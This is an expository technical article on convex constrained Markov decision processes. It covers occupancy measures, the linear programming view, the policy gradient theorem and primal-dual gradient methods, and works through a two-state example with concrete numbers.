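# Convex constrained Markov decision processes and the policy gradient theorem

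## Occupancy measures and the constrained problem, from linear to convex

A convex constrained Markov decision process (convex CMDP) models repeated decision-making under limits. An agent moves through a set of situations and chooses an action in each. It looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises a concave function of how it divides its time among situations and actions, while keeping a convex function of the same division below a ceiling. The model extends the ordinary constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which both functions are linear and to which operations researchers have applied linear programming since the 1960s. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the consequences of its actions, a common way to improve a policy is to adjust its parameters along a gradient. The policy gradient theorem gives a formula for computing this gradient from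 experience.

The policy gradient theorem in its usual form does not apply to the convex problem, because it assumes a fixed reward, and the reward derived from a nonlinear objective or constraint changes with the policy. The gradient still exists when the functions are smooth, and researchers have found several ways to compute it, each with its own assumptions.

### The decision process and its time shares

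A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads next to state s′. The starting state follows a distribution ρ. A policy π assigns to each state s a probability π(a|s) for every action a. At each step t the agent earns a reward r(s,a) that depends on the current state and action, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the rewards that come later. The discounted return of a policy is the expected value of the whole stream:

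V(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its undiscounted value. A policy of this kind looks only at the current state. When the return is the only concern, some policy that ignores the past does as well as any policy with access to the full history, as Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) recall in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*.

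The central object in what follows is the occupancy measure λ, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair:

λ(s,a) = (1−γ) · [ Pr(s₀=s, a₀=a) + γ Pr(s₁=s, a₁=a) + γ² Pr(s₂=s, a₂=a) + … ]

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), so the factor 1−γ in front makes the entries of λ sum to one. If the process ends after each step with probability 1−γ, then λ(s,a) is the probability that the agent's last step is to take action a in state s.

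The return is a weighted sum of these shares. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of being at that pair times its reward. Multiply by γᵗ, add over all t, and collect the terms that belong to one pair (s,a). What stands in front of r(s,a) is then exactly λ(s,a)/(1−γ), so

V(π) = (1/(1−γ)) · Σ λ(s,a) r(s,a),

with the sum over all state-action pairs. The policy affects only λ and the reward is a fixed list of weights, so the return is a linear function of λ, the inner product of the two lists up to a constant. An objective of this form is additive.

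Many papers leave out the factor 1−γ. *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024), for example, uses an unnormalised measure whose entries sum to 1/(1−γ). For linear objectives, this constant factor doesn't change which policies are optimal. Nonlinear objectives need more care. At γ = 0.9, the unnormalised measure is ten times λ, so the squared distance between two measures is a hundred times larger, and any limit on that distance must be scaled by the same factor.

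A very small example will serve throughout. State A offers two actions, "stay", which keeps the agent in A, and "go", which moves it to state B. B is absorbing: it has a single action, and the agent never leaves. The process starts in A, γ = 0.9, and the policy has one free number, the probability p of choosing "stay". The agent is still in A at step t with probability pᵗ, so the share of time in A is

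d = 0.1 · (1 + 0.9p + (0.9p)² + …) = 0.1/(1 − 0.9p).

| p | d, share of time in A | λ(A, stay) | λ(A, go) | share of time in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.818 |
| 8/9 | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.056 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The relation between p and d is strongly curved. Raising p, the probability of staying, from 0 to 1/2 adds only 0.08 to d, while raising it from 8/9 to 1 adds 0.5.

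### The polytope of achievable shares

Not every list of non-negative numbers that sums to one is the occupancy measure of some policy. In the example no policy can spend less than a tenth of its time in A, since it starts there. The general condition is a conservation law, the Bellman flow equations. For every state s,

Σₐ λ(s,a) = (1−γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) λ(s′,a′),

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s′,a′). The left side is the share of time in s. On the right, the first term is the share that comes from starting in s, and the second is the share that flows in from wherever the agent was one step before, shrunk by γ. In the example at p = 8/9, the equation for A reads 0.5 = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.444, and the equation for B reads 0.5 = 0.9 × (0.056 + 0.5). Adding the equations over all states gives a total of (1−γ) plus γ times the total, which forces the total to be one, so normalisation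 needs no equation of its own.

Every occupancy measure satisfies these equations. The converse is also true, and it is what makes λ usable as a decision variable. Take any non-negative λ that satisfies them and define a policy by

π(a|s) = λ(s,a) / Σ λ(s,a′),

the share of the time in s that goes to action a. If the agent follows this π, its state shares must satisfy the flow equations with π's own transition matrix. Those equations have exactly one solution when γ < 1, because, as Belomestny and colleagues show, the identity matrix minus γ times the transition matrix is always invertible. The state shares of the given λ are one solution, so they are the solution, and λ is the occupancy measure of π. The rule breaks down only in a state whose share is zero. There any choice will do, since the agent never arrives.

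So the set Λ of all occupancy measures is the solution set of a finite list of linear equations and inequalities, which makes it a convex polytope. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits this description to Kallenberg's work of 1994, though the ideas behind it are older. In the example, an occupancy measure has three coordinates that must satisfy two equations, so Λ is a line segment. Its endpoints are the occupancy measures of the policy that goes at once (p = 0) and the policy that always stays (p = 1). In general, the corners of Λ belong to deterministic policies, which pick one action per state, and every other point is a mixture of corners.

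A mixture here averages time shares, not action probabilities. The midpoint of the segment has d = 0.55, with λ(A, stay) = 0.5 and λ(A, go) = 0.05. The recovery rule turns this into p = 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities instead gives p = 0.5, for which d is only 0.182. The policy therefore varies nonlinearly along a straight line in λ, which causes much of the later difficulty.

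### Constraints and the linear program

Because the return is linear in λ and the achievable λ form a polytope, finding the best policy is a linear program, which means maximising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. The idea dates from 1960, when D'Epenoux gave a linear program for the discounted problem and Manne (1960), in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, used an inventory problem to show how to write a sequential decision under uncertainty as a linear program. Manne presented the technique as a possible alternative to the functional equations of dynamic programming, which relate the value of each state to the values of the states that follow it, but said in the abstract that its numerical advantage was uncertain.

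Side constraints gave the linear program a clearer advantage. Suppose that each state-action pair also carries a cost c(s,a) and that the expected discounted cost must not exceed a budget b. Dynamic programming chooses actions state by state, but the budget ties the states together, because the cost incurred in some states limits how much can be incurred in the others. In the linear program, the budget is just one more linear constraint. Derman and Klein (1965), in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, argued that for processes of finite length, fixed or random, linear programming could handle large numbers of side constraints that would be hard to handle with dynamic programming. Their result did not cover the infinite discounted problem.

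In the notation above, the discounted CMDP is

maximise (1/(1−γ)) Σ r(s,a) λ(s,a) over λ in Λ, subject to (1/(1−γ)) Σ c(s,a) λ(s,a) ≤ b.

Because the entries of λ sum to one, subtracting (1−γ)b from every cost makes the right side zero, the form used in most of the recent papers. The recovery rule then gives the policy from the program's solution.

In the example, suppose each step in A earns a reward of 1 and uses one unit of a resource, with a budget of 5 discounted units. A policy with share d earns 10d and uses 10d, so the optimum is d = 0.5, which means p = 8/9. Neither deterministic policy achieves this, since always staying uses 10 units and exceeds the budget, while going at once is allowed but earns 1 instead of 5. The optimal λ is a mixture of the two corners, with weight 4/9 on always staying and 5/9 on going at once. An agent that picked one of the two deterministic policies at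 the start with these probabilities, and then stuck to it, would have the same occupancy measure as one that randomises at every step. Its expected return and cost would therefore also be the same, although individual runs would look quite different.

This pattern is general. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that with K linear constraints, the optimum may not be a corner, but it is still a mixture of at most K+1 corners. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives a similar bound for policies. With M constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. The example reaches this bound, with one constraint and one extra action.

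A constraint can also make the best policy depend on where the process starts, whereas an unconstrained MDP always has a policy that is optimal from every state. Suppose the example starts in A only half of the time, and otherwise in B. Always staying then uses 5 discounted units in expectation, which the budget allows, so the optimal p rises from 8/9 to 1. Optimality in a CMDP is therefore always relative to the initial distribution ρ.

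By the 1990s the linear theory was close to complete. Operations researchers were also studying what they called "nonstandard" problems, which included side constraints, multiple criteria and trade-offs between the mean and the variance of the reward. Interest in going beyond a single expected sum is therefore much older than its revival in reinforcement learning. They also knew that constrained problems are easier with discounting. Under the long-run average reward, a constrained problem may have no optimal stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) when the process can settle into several separate groups of states. Altman (1994), in *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, proved that stationary policies suffice for the discounted constrained problem even with countably many states, and gave a linear program, with countably many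 variables, to find one. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, the book that later papers cite as the standard reference, first characterises the achievable occupation measures (an older name for occupancy measures) and then uses them to reduce the dynamic problem to a linear program.

### The convex problem on the same polytope

The step from the linear to the convex problem is short when written in λ. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, state it as

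maximise f(λ) over λ in Λ, subject to g(λ) ≤ 0,

with f concave and g convex. The polytope is the one from the linear problem, with the same flow equations and the same recovery rule. The ordinary CMDP is the special case in which f and g are both linear. They keep to one constraint for brevity, and their method extends to several.

This is still a convex program. Because g is convex, the set of λ with g(λ) ≤ 0 is convex, and so is its intersection with Λ. Every local maximum of a concave function on a convex set is global. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) makes the same observation for the unconstrained problem, often called concave utility reinforcement learning, where the feasible set is still convex although the objective may be nonlinear.

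Some useful objectives are concave in λ but are not a fixed reward summed over time, such as spreading visits evenly over the states (an entropy objective) or imitating an expert's behaviour. Constraints can also be nonlinear. Ying and colleagues give the example of an agent that must not stray too far from a policy already known to be safe, so the distance between λ and the safe policy's occupancy measure λ₀ must stay below a threshold. In principle, one could approximate this constraint with many linear ones, one for each flat face of a polytope that fits around the allowed ball. With two hundred thousand coordinates, though, a decent fit would need too many faces to be practical.

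The optimum of a convex CMDP can lie anywhere in Λ, even without constraints. Suppose the goal in the example is to spend 30 per cent of the time in A, so that f(λ) = −(d − 0.3)². The best policy has d = 0.3, which requires p = 20/27, or about 0.74. With a linear objective and no constraints, some deterministic policy would be optimal, but here neither deterministic policy achieves d = 0.3.

Some of the linear theory does carry over to the convex case. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for a linear reward and cost, that if every unconstrained optimum exceeds the budget, then every constrained optimum uses exactly the whole budget. If a constrained optimum had budget to spare, it could be mixed with a little of an unconstrained optimum. Since Λ is convex, the mixture is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy would have a higher reward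 and, if the added portion were small enough, would stay within the budget, so the original could not have been optimal. The argument uses linearity only to compare the mixture's reward and cost with the weighted averages for the two optima. The result also holds for convex CMDPs, because a concave objective is at least the weighted average at the mixture and a convex cost is at most the weighted average.

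The convex form does not cover some reasonable constraints. Belomestny and colleagues define a CMDP so that each constraint can have its own discount factor, which is useful when a cost matters mainly in the near term. Such a cost is linear in the occupancy measure for its own discount factor, but not in the λ of the objective. In the example, suppose the objective uses 0.9 and the cost uses 0.5. The share of time in A at the cost's discount factor is 0.5/(1 − 0.5p), which equals 9d/(8d + 1). This function is concave in d, and an upper bound on a concave function does not in general define a convex set. In this example, with a single free number, the allowed values of d still form an interval, but with many states the allowed set may not be convex. The convex CMDP assumes a single discount factor, and the papers seldom discuss this assumption.

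A nonlinear objective changes the role of the reward in gradient methods. For a linear objective, the gradient with respect to λ is the reward, up to the constant 1/(1−γ), and is the same at every policy. For a nonlinear f, the gradient depends on the current policy's occupancy measure. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* treats this gradient as a local reward, one for each policy. In the 30 per cent example, the local reward for time in A is −2(d − 0.3). It is 0.24 for a policy that stays half the time, so time in A is rewarded, and −0.4 for a policy with p = 8/9, so time in A is penalized.

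### Why the search runs over policy parameters

Although the problem is convex in λ, solving for λ directly is hard, mainly because λ has one entry for every state-action pair. Ying and colleagues test their method on a small navigation task in which an agent moves about a plane with five possible actions. They divide the plane into a 200 by 200 grid, so λ has 200,000 entries, linked by 40,000 flow equations. If a state consisted of thirty yes-or-no features, λ would have more than a billion entries. The policy in the navigation task, by contrast, is a neural network with two layers of 64 neurons.

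The other obstacle is that the flow equations contain the transition probabilities P, which the agent in reinforcement learning usually does not know. It can only act and see what happens. In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (2023), Ding, Zhang and colleagues prefer direct search over policies to the linear program, partly because simulated runs of a policy are enough to estimate its gradient. They add that direct search copes with large state spaces through parameterisation and lets one optimise and monitor the value functions of interest directly. In a companion paper of the same year, *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and others call optimisation over occupancy measures "indirect" policy search.

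The indirect route remains a sound choice for small problems. Ying and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Bai and co-workers that solves the convex CMDP directly in λ, reaching an error of ε with on the order of 1/ε² samples. Ying and colleagues object only that the method does not extend to state spaces large enough to require approximation.

Direct search replaces λ with a vector of parameters θ, for instance the weights of a neural network. The network gives each action in each state a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Each θ determines a policy, the policy determines an occupancy measure λ(θ), and the problem becomes

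maximise f(λ(θ)) over θ, subject to g(λ(θ)) ≤ 0.

In the example a single parameter θ is enough, with p = e^θ/(1 + e^θ). The value p = 8/9 corresponds to θ = ln 8, about 2.08. No finite θ gives either of the two deterministic policies, which appear only as limits. This is why Ying and colleagues require only that the occupancy measures of the policies θ can express come arbitrarily close to every point of Λ. The requirement matters because, when a network is too small to represent every policy, the occupancy measures it can produce form a curved subset of Λ. A mixture of two of them may lie outside that subset, so the convexity of the original problem can no longer be relied on.

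Even when θ can represent every policy, the problem is not convex in θ. In the example, d equals (1 + e^θ)/(10 + e^θ), an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and switches from convex to concave at θ = ln 10, about 2.3. So even a simple objective, a reward of 1 for each step in A, is not concave in θ. It is not concave in p either, since the table gives a value of 0.182 at p = 0.5, well below 0.55, the average of the values at the two ends. General convex optimisation therefore does not guarantee that following the gradient in θ will lead to the best policy, and progress will be slow where the curve is nearly flat.

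The two-state example also shows why a local maximum in θ can be guaranteed to be global. As θ increases, d strictly increases, so each value of d between 0.1 and 1 corresponds to exactly one θ. Any local maximum of f(λ(θ)) in θ is therefore also a local maximum of f in d, and since f is concave in d, that maximum is global. The bends in the curve affect how fast a gradient method moves but not where the maximum is.

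## The policy gradient theorem and its reliance on additive rewards, 1992 to 2020

To improve a policy by adjusting θ, an agent needs the gradient of its return, which it must find without knowing the transition probabilities. When the objective is additive, it can estimate the gradient from its own runs. The standard tools are the REINFORCE algorithm (1992) and the policy gradient theorem (1999), which both rely on a reward that stays fixed as the policy changes. Gradient methods for linear CMDPs kept that assumption, because a linear constraint can become part of the reward.

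### REINFORCE

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, began with a learner that receives a reward immediately after each choice. Suppose it picks action a with probability π(a), which depends on θ, and earns r(a). The gradient of its expected reward is

∇ Σ π(a) r(a) = Σ r(a) ∇π(a) = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a).

The first equality holds because r(a) does not depend on θ, so the gradient applies only to π. The second uses the rule ∇log π = ∇π/π. The right side is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so the learner can estimate it by acting. It draws an action, observes the reward and changes θ by a small step along r(a) ∇log π(a). Williams proved that with one learning rate for all parameters, the average step is proportional to the true gradient.

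The learner may also subtract a baseline b from the reward. This does not change the average step, because the action probabilities sum to one and their gradients therefore sum to zero. Williams had no theory for choosing b, but reported from experiments that a baseline that tracks recent rewards can greatly speed up learning.

Williams stated that the derivation requires the reward for each input-output pair to come from a distribution that does not change over time. Otherwise the expected reward could depend on the time step and the history as well as the parameters, and there would be no single function of the parameters to maximize.

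Williams extended the rule to episodes of several steps with one reward r at the end. The update is (r − b) times the sum of ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) over the episode. The probability of an episode is the product of the starting probability, the action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum in which only the action terms depend on θ, so the transition probabilities do not appear in the update.

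In this version, the score of a run can be any fixed function of the run, not only a sum of rewards, provided that the objective is the average score over runs. A goal such as spending 30 per cent of the time in state A, on average over all runs, does not have this form, because whether a run with a long stay in A helps or hurts depends on how long the other runs stay there.

Williams could not prove that the algorithm converges. It was already known that, in the special case of two actions, the learner always settles on one of them, and with some probability on the worse one, even though its average step always favours the better one. The episodic version was especially slow in simulations because it spreads credit evenly over all the steps of an episode.

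### The policy gradient theorem

To assign credit to single actions, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, used action values. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Write V(s) for the expected return from state s. The two are linked by the Bellman recursion:

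V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a),

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

Differentiating the first line with the product rule gives

∇V(s) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a) + Σₐ π(a|s) ∇Q(s,a).

In the second line, neither r nor P depends on θ, so ∇Q(s,a) is simply γ Σ P(s′|s,a) ∇V(s′). The gradient at s is therefore a local term, Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a), plus γ times the average gradient at the next state. The same formula applies at the next state, and the one after that. Unrolling it leaves a sum of local terms, in which the term for state s has the weight γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s) at each step t. These weights add up to λ(s)/(1−γ), where λ(s) is the share of time in s over all actions. The result is the policy gradient theorem:

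∇V(π) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ λ(s,a) Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s).

Sutton and colleagues stressed that the formula has no term for the effect of θ on the distribution of states. Changing the policy does change which states the agent visits, but the recursion already accounts for this because an action's Q includes the value of the states it leads to.

The two-state example confirms this. Each step in A earns a reward of 1, and each step in B earns nothing. At p = 0.5 the return from A is 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.82. Staying has an action value of 1 + 0.9 × 1.82 = 2.64, and going has an action value of 1. The share of time in A is 0.182, so the theorem gives a slope with respect to p of 10 × 0.182 × (2.64 − 1), or about 2.98. Differentiating 1/(1 − 0.9p) directly gives 0.9/(1 − 0.9p)², which is also about 2.98.

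The derivation relies on the Bellman recursion, which splits the return into the immediate reward and the expected return from the next state. This works only if the objective is a sum over steps and the value of s′ does not depend on how much time the policy spends in other states. The derivation also sets ∇r(s,a) = 0 because the reward is fixed. If the reward depended on θ, this term would remain when the recursion is unrolled and would add (1/(1−γ)) Σ λ(s,a) ∇r(s,a) to the gradient.

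The action value needs a fixed reward for a similar reason. Q(s,a) adds up the rewards the agent has yet to collect, so every state-action pair it may reach must have a definite reward. With these rewards fixed, Q is determined by the policy and the environment, and an agent can learn it separately and reuse it.

Sampling also depends on additive rewards. An agent rarely knows Q, but the discounted sum of the rewards it collects after taking action a in state s equals Q(s,a) on average. Substituting this sum for Q gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and Sutton and colleagues note that this leads back to REINFORCE. A single run is enough for an estimate because the agent receives a reward at every step and the return is linear in those rewards.

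Suppose in the example that p = 0.5 comes from the softmax parameter θ = 0. Then ∇log π is 0.5 for staying and −0.5 for going. A run that stays twice and then goes collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 from the first step on, 1.9 from the second and 1 from the third. Its gradient estimate is

0.5 × 2.71 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.9 − 0.81 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.81.

A run that goes at once gives an estimate of −0.5. The true gradient in θ is 2.98 × p(1−p), about 0.74, which is exactly the average estimate over all possible runs. The agent used neither the transition probabilities nor λ, but its estimates vary widely.

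Subtracting a baseline from the action value reduces the scatter of the gradient estimates. The usual baseline is V(s), which gives the advantage, Adv(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), a measure of how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. In the example, the advantages at p = 0.5 are +0.82 for staying and −0.82 for going. Sutton and colleagues showed that adding any function of the state to the action value leaves the gradient unchanged, though it can change the variance of the estimates considerably. They also proved that a learned approximation can replace Q without introducing an error if it is fitted on the policy's own runs and its gradient with respect to its own parameters equals ∇log π. With such an approximation and suitably shrinking steps, the gradient of the return goes to zero. This was the first proof that a form of policy iteration with a general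 differentiable approximator converges, though only to a locally optimal policy.

### The exact gap between two policies

A gradient describes small changes only. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for changes of any size, now called the performance difference lemma. For any two policies π and π′,

V(π′) − V(π) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ λ′(s,a) Adv(s,a),

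where λ′ is the occupancy measure of the new policy π′ and Adv is the advantage under the old policy π.

The proof adds γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) to the reward at each step of a trajectory of π′, where V is the value function of the old policy π. In the discounted sum, all the added terms cancel except −V(s₀), so the sum is the return of π′ minus V(s₀). On average, r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s) is the advantage of a in s, so the same sum is also the total discounted advantage along the trajectory. The proof uses the same reward function for both policies, and the equality fails when a concave objective replaces the return.

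In the example, moving from p = 0.5 to p = 8/9 raises the return from 1.82 to 5. The new policy's average advantage in A is (8/9 − 1/9) × 0.82, about 0.64, and its share of time in A is 0.5, so the lemma gives 10 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 3.18, the exact difference. Using the old policy's share, 0.182, gives only 1.16, the same as the linear estimate from the gradient. This is too low because the new policy spends much more time in A, where its better choices raise the return.

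The lemma weights states by how often the new policy visits them, but the agent has not tried that policy yet. Kakade and Langford therefore used cautious updates, in which the agent follows a proposed policy π′ with a small probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. If π′ has a positive average advantage 𝔸 over the states that the old policy visits, a suitable α guarantees an improvement of at least 𝔸²/(8R), where R is the largest possible reward and all values are multiplied by 1−γ, as in their paper. Switching entirely to π′ (α = 1) could make performance much worse, because the agent may end up in states where π′ chooses badly.

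The natural gradient avoids the problem in another way. An ordinary gradient step depends on how θ happens to encode the policy. The natural gradient corrects for this with the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in θ changes the action probabilities. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse it for a softmax policy with one parameter for each state-action pair. There the step simplifies to

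π′(a|s) = π(a|s) · exp(η Adv(s,a)/(1−γ)) / Z(s),

where η is the step size and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. The shares λ have cancelled, so the step is as strong in rarely visited states as in common ones.

In each state, the advantages average to zero under the old policy. The step shifts probability towards actions with higher advantages, so their average under the new policy is at least zero. Every state then adds a non-negative amount to the sum in the performance difference lemma, however often the new policy visits it, so the return cannot fall from any starting state, at any step size. Agarwal and colleagues use this to show that, with exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough η, the method comes within ε of the best return after at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) steps. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 steps, regardless of the number of states and actions.

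### Why gradient ascent can find the best policy

The return is not concave in the policy even without constraints. In the two-state example it is convex in p, the wrong shape for maximisation, with a slope that grows from 0.9 at p = 0 to 90 at p = 1. Agarwal and colleagues give a small example in which the return is non-concave both in the action probabilities and in softmax parameters. Non-concavity in the policy has therefore been present since the first policy gradient methods, and nonlinear objectives did not introduce it.

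What rescues the additive problem is a property called gradient domination: the distance to the best achievable value is at most a constant times the improvement that the gradient promises. If the gradient promises no improvement in any allowed direction, the distance must be zero, so the policy is optimal. Write λ* for the occupancy measure of an optimal policy. For policies described directly by their action probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues prove that

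V* − V(π) ≤ M · G(π), with M = maxₛ λ*(s)/λ(s).

G(π) is the largest first-order gain from moving towards any other policy, that is, the change in the policy times the gradient.

The proof applies the performance difference lemma with the optimal policy as the new policy. The gap V* − V(π) equals 1/(1−γ) times the advantage of the optimal policy's actions, weighted by λ*. Replacing those actions with the best action in each state can only increase the sum. Replacing the weights λ*(s) with λ(s) then adds a factor of at most M to the bound. The remaining term is the best advantage in each state, weighted by the current policy's shares λ(s), and it equals G(π) by the policy gradient theorem.

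In the example at p = 0.5, the optimal policy always stays, so λ*(A) = 1 and M = 1/0.182 = 5.5. Raising p to 1 gives the largest first-order gain, 0.5 × 2.98 = 1.49. Multiplying this gain by M gives 8.18, which equals the true gap, 10 − 1.82.

The constant M can be enormous, or even infinite if the current policy never visits a state that matters. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a long chain of states that has a reward only at the far end. In each state, one of four actions moves the agent forward. If the policy takes that action less than a quarter of the time, then on a chain of 1,000 steps with a matching discount factor, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻¹¹⁹, while the return is at least 125 below the best. A gradient method would effectively stop at this policy, although methods that explore deliberately solve such chains in a reasonable number of samples.

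One remedy is to start training runs from many different states. If a run starts in state s with probability ν(s), the policy's share of time in s is at least (1−γ)ν(s), which keeps M finite. Gradient ascent on the action probabilities, with a projection back to valid probabilities after each step, then takes on the order of 1/ε² steps to reach an error of ε. The number of steps also grows with the number of states and actions and with the square of the mismatch between λ* and ν.

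With softmax parameters, the gradient for each action is proportional to both the action's advantage and its probability, so it also vanishes when the policy has almost ruled out the best action. Agarwal and colleagues proved only that plain gradient ascent converges eventually, and conjectured that it may take exponentially long. Adding a penalty on very small probabilities restores a polynomial rate. The natural gradient needs neither this penalty nor a bound on M.

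### One reward for the objective and the constraint

For a constrained problem, the standard device is the Lagrangian, which charges the agent a price μ ≥ 0, the multiplier, for each unit by which it exceeds its limit. In the general notation it is f(λ) − μg(λ). In a linear CMDP, with (1−γ)b already subtracted from every cost so that the limit is zero, it is V_r(π) − μV_c(π), where the subscripts mark the return computed from r and the expected cost computed from c. Both are inner products with the same λ, so they combine:

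V_r(π) − μV_c(π) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ λ(s,a) (r(s,a) − μc(s,a)).

For a given μ, this is the return of an ordinary MDP with reward r − μc. The policy gradient theorem therefore applies with Q_r − μQ_c in place of Q, and sampling, the performance difference lemma and gradient domination also apply unchanged. The multiplier μ changes during training, but the gradient with respect to θ is taken with μ held fixed, so the term ∇r(s,a) in the theorem's derivation is still zero.

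Consider the earlier example with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 in A, and a budget of 5. A policy with share d earns 10d and exceeds the budget by 10d − 5, so the Lagrangian is

10d − μ(10d − 5) = 10d(1 − μ) + 5μ.

If μ < 1, the best policy always stays and uses twice the budget. If μ > 1, the best policy goes at once and earns 1 instead of 5. If μ = 1, every policy scores 5, so maximizing the Lagrangian does not single out the correct answer, d = 0.5. Finding the right μ and then solving an ordinary MDP is therefore not enough. In their paper on last-iterate convergence, Ding and colleagues call the assumption that it is enough the scalarization fallacy.

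The solution is to treat the problem as a game in which the policy maximises the Lagrangian and the multiplier minimises it. If some policy strictly satisfies the constraint (Slater's condition), the optimal constrained policy and the optimal multiplier form an equilibrium whose value is the constrained optimum. In the example, the maximum of the Lagrangian over policies is 10 − 5μ for μ below 1 and 1 + 4μ for μ above 1. This maximum is smallest at μ = 1, where it equals 5, the constrained optimum.

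A primal-dual method plays both sides at once. At each step it improves the policy a little for the reward r − μc and then changes the price according to the budget:

μ ← μ + η₂ (V_c(π) − b), kept between zero and an upper limit.

Here c is the original cost, and η₂ is the step size for the multiplier μ. The multiplier rises when the policy's cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is below it. Ding and colleagues introduced a version with natural gradient steps, called NPG-PD, in a 2020 conference paper. For a softmax policy with one parameter per state-action pair, the policy update uses the same exponential formula as before, with Adv_r − μAdv_c as the advantage.

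Ding and colleagues show in the 2023 journal version that, with exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall in return over T steps is at most 7/((1−γ)²√T). Their bound on the average constraint violation is also proportional to 1/√T, with a constant that depends on the slack in Slater's condition. Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions. At γ = 0.9 the first bound is 700/√T, so a worst-case guarantee of an average shortfall of at most 0.1 requires 49 million steps, compared with 2,000 for the unconstrained natural gradient.

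The slower rate comes from a compromise in choosing η₂, the multiplier's step size. If the multiplier moves quickly, the reward r − μc keeps changing and undoes some of the policy's progress, but if it moves slowly, the method reacts late to violations. Setting η₂ in proportion to 1/√T balances the two errors. Each natural gradient step still improves the combined value V_r − μV_c at the current μ, but Ding and colleagues note that neither the return nor the cost has to improve separately.

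| Method | Problem | Steps to reach error ε | Grows with the number of states? | Bound applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | unconstrained | order 1/ε² | yes | best policy found |
| Natural gradient | unconstrained | order 1/ε | no | final policy |
| Primal-dual, plain gradient | linear constraint | order 1/ε⁴ | yes | average over training |
| Primal-dual, natural gradient (NPG-PD) | linear constraint | order 1/ε² | no | average over training |

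The result for the plain primal-dual gradient also requires a starting policy whose return is at least that of the constrained optimum, which Ding and colleagues describe as restrictive. For policies with fewer parameters than state-action pairs, such as neural networks, the bounds for the natural gradient version contain an extra error that does not shrink with more steps. When the agent estimates its gradients from runs, the 2020 analysis needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples, and the 2023 version lowers this to 1/ε⁴.

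### What an average can hide

The bounds for the constrained methods apply to the average of the policies produced in training, and individual policies can be far from that average. In the example, suppose that training alternates between a policy with d = 0.1 and one with d = 0.9. The first earns 1 and uses 1 unit of the budget, while the second earns 9 and uses 9. On average they earn 5 and use 5, so the average shortfall and the average violation are both zero. Yet neither policy is optimal, and the second uses nearly twice the budget.

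This back-and-forth is called oscillation, and the update rule tends to produce it. Suppose the multiplier μ starts at 0. The policy shifts towards staying, since time in A carries no penalty yet. Once d passes 0.5, μ begins to rise, but the policy keeps shifting towards staying until μ reaches 1, so it overshoots. The policy then turns back, but μ keeps rising as long as d is above 0.5. By the time d returns to 0.5, μ is too high, and the policy overshoots in the other direction.

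*ReLOAD* (2023) explains informally why only some constraints make training swing between the two rewards. If the limit is so strict that the policy always violates it, the multiplier only rises and the constraint comes to dominate training. If the limit is so loose that no policy violates it, the multiplier falls to zero and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP. Limits between these extremes cause the swings, and these are the constraints that make a CMDP worth solving.

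Averaging the policies' time shares can still produce a usable policy, as in the earlier mixture of two deterministic policies. The agent can store every policy from training and draw one at random at the start of each run, which gives exactly the average return and the average cost. Ding and colleagues use the single policy with the same averaged time shares in their proof.

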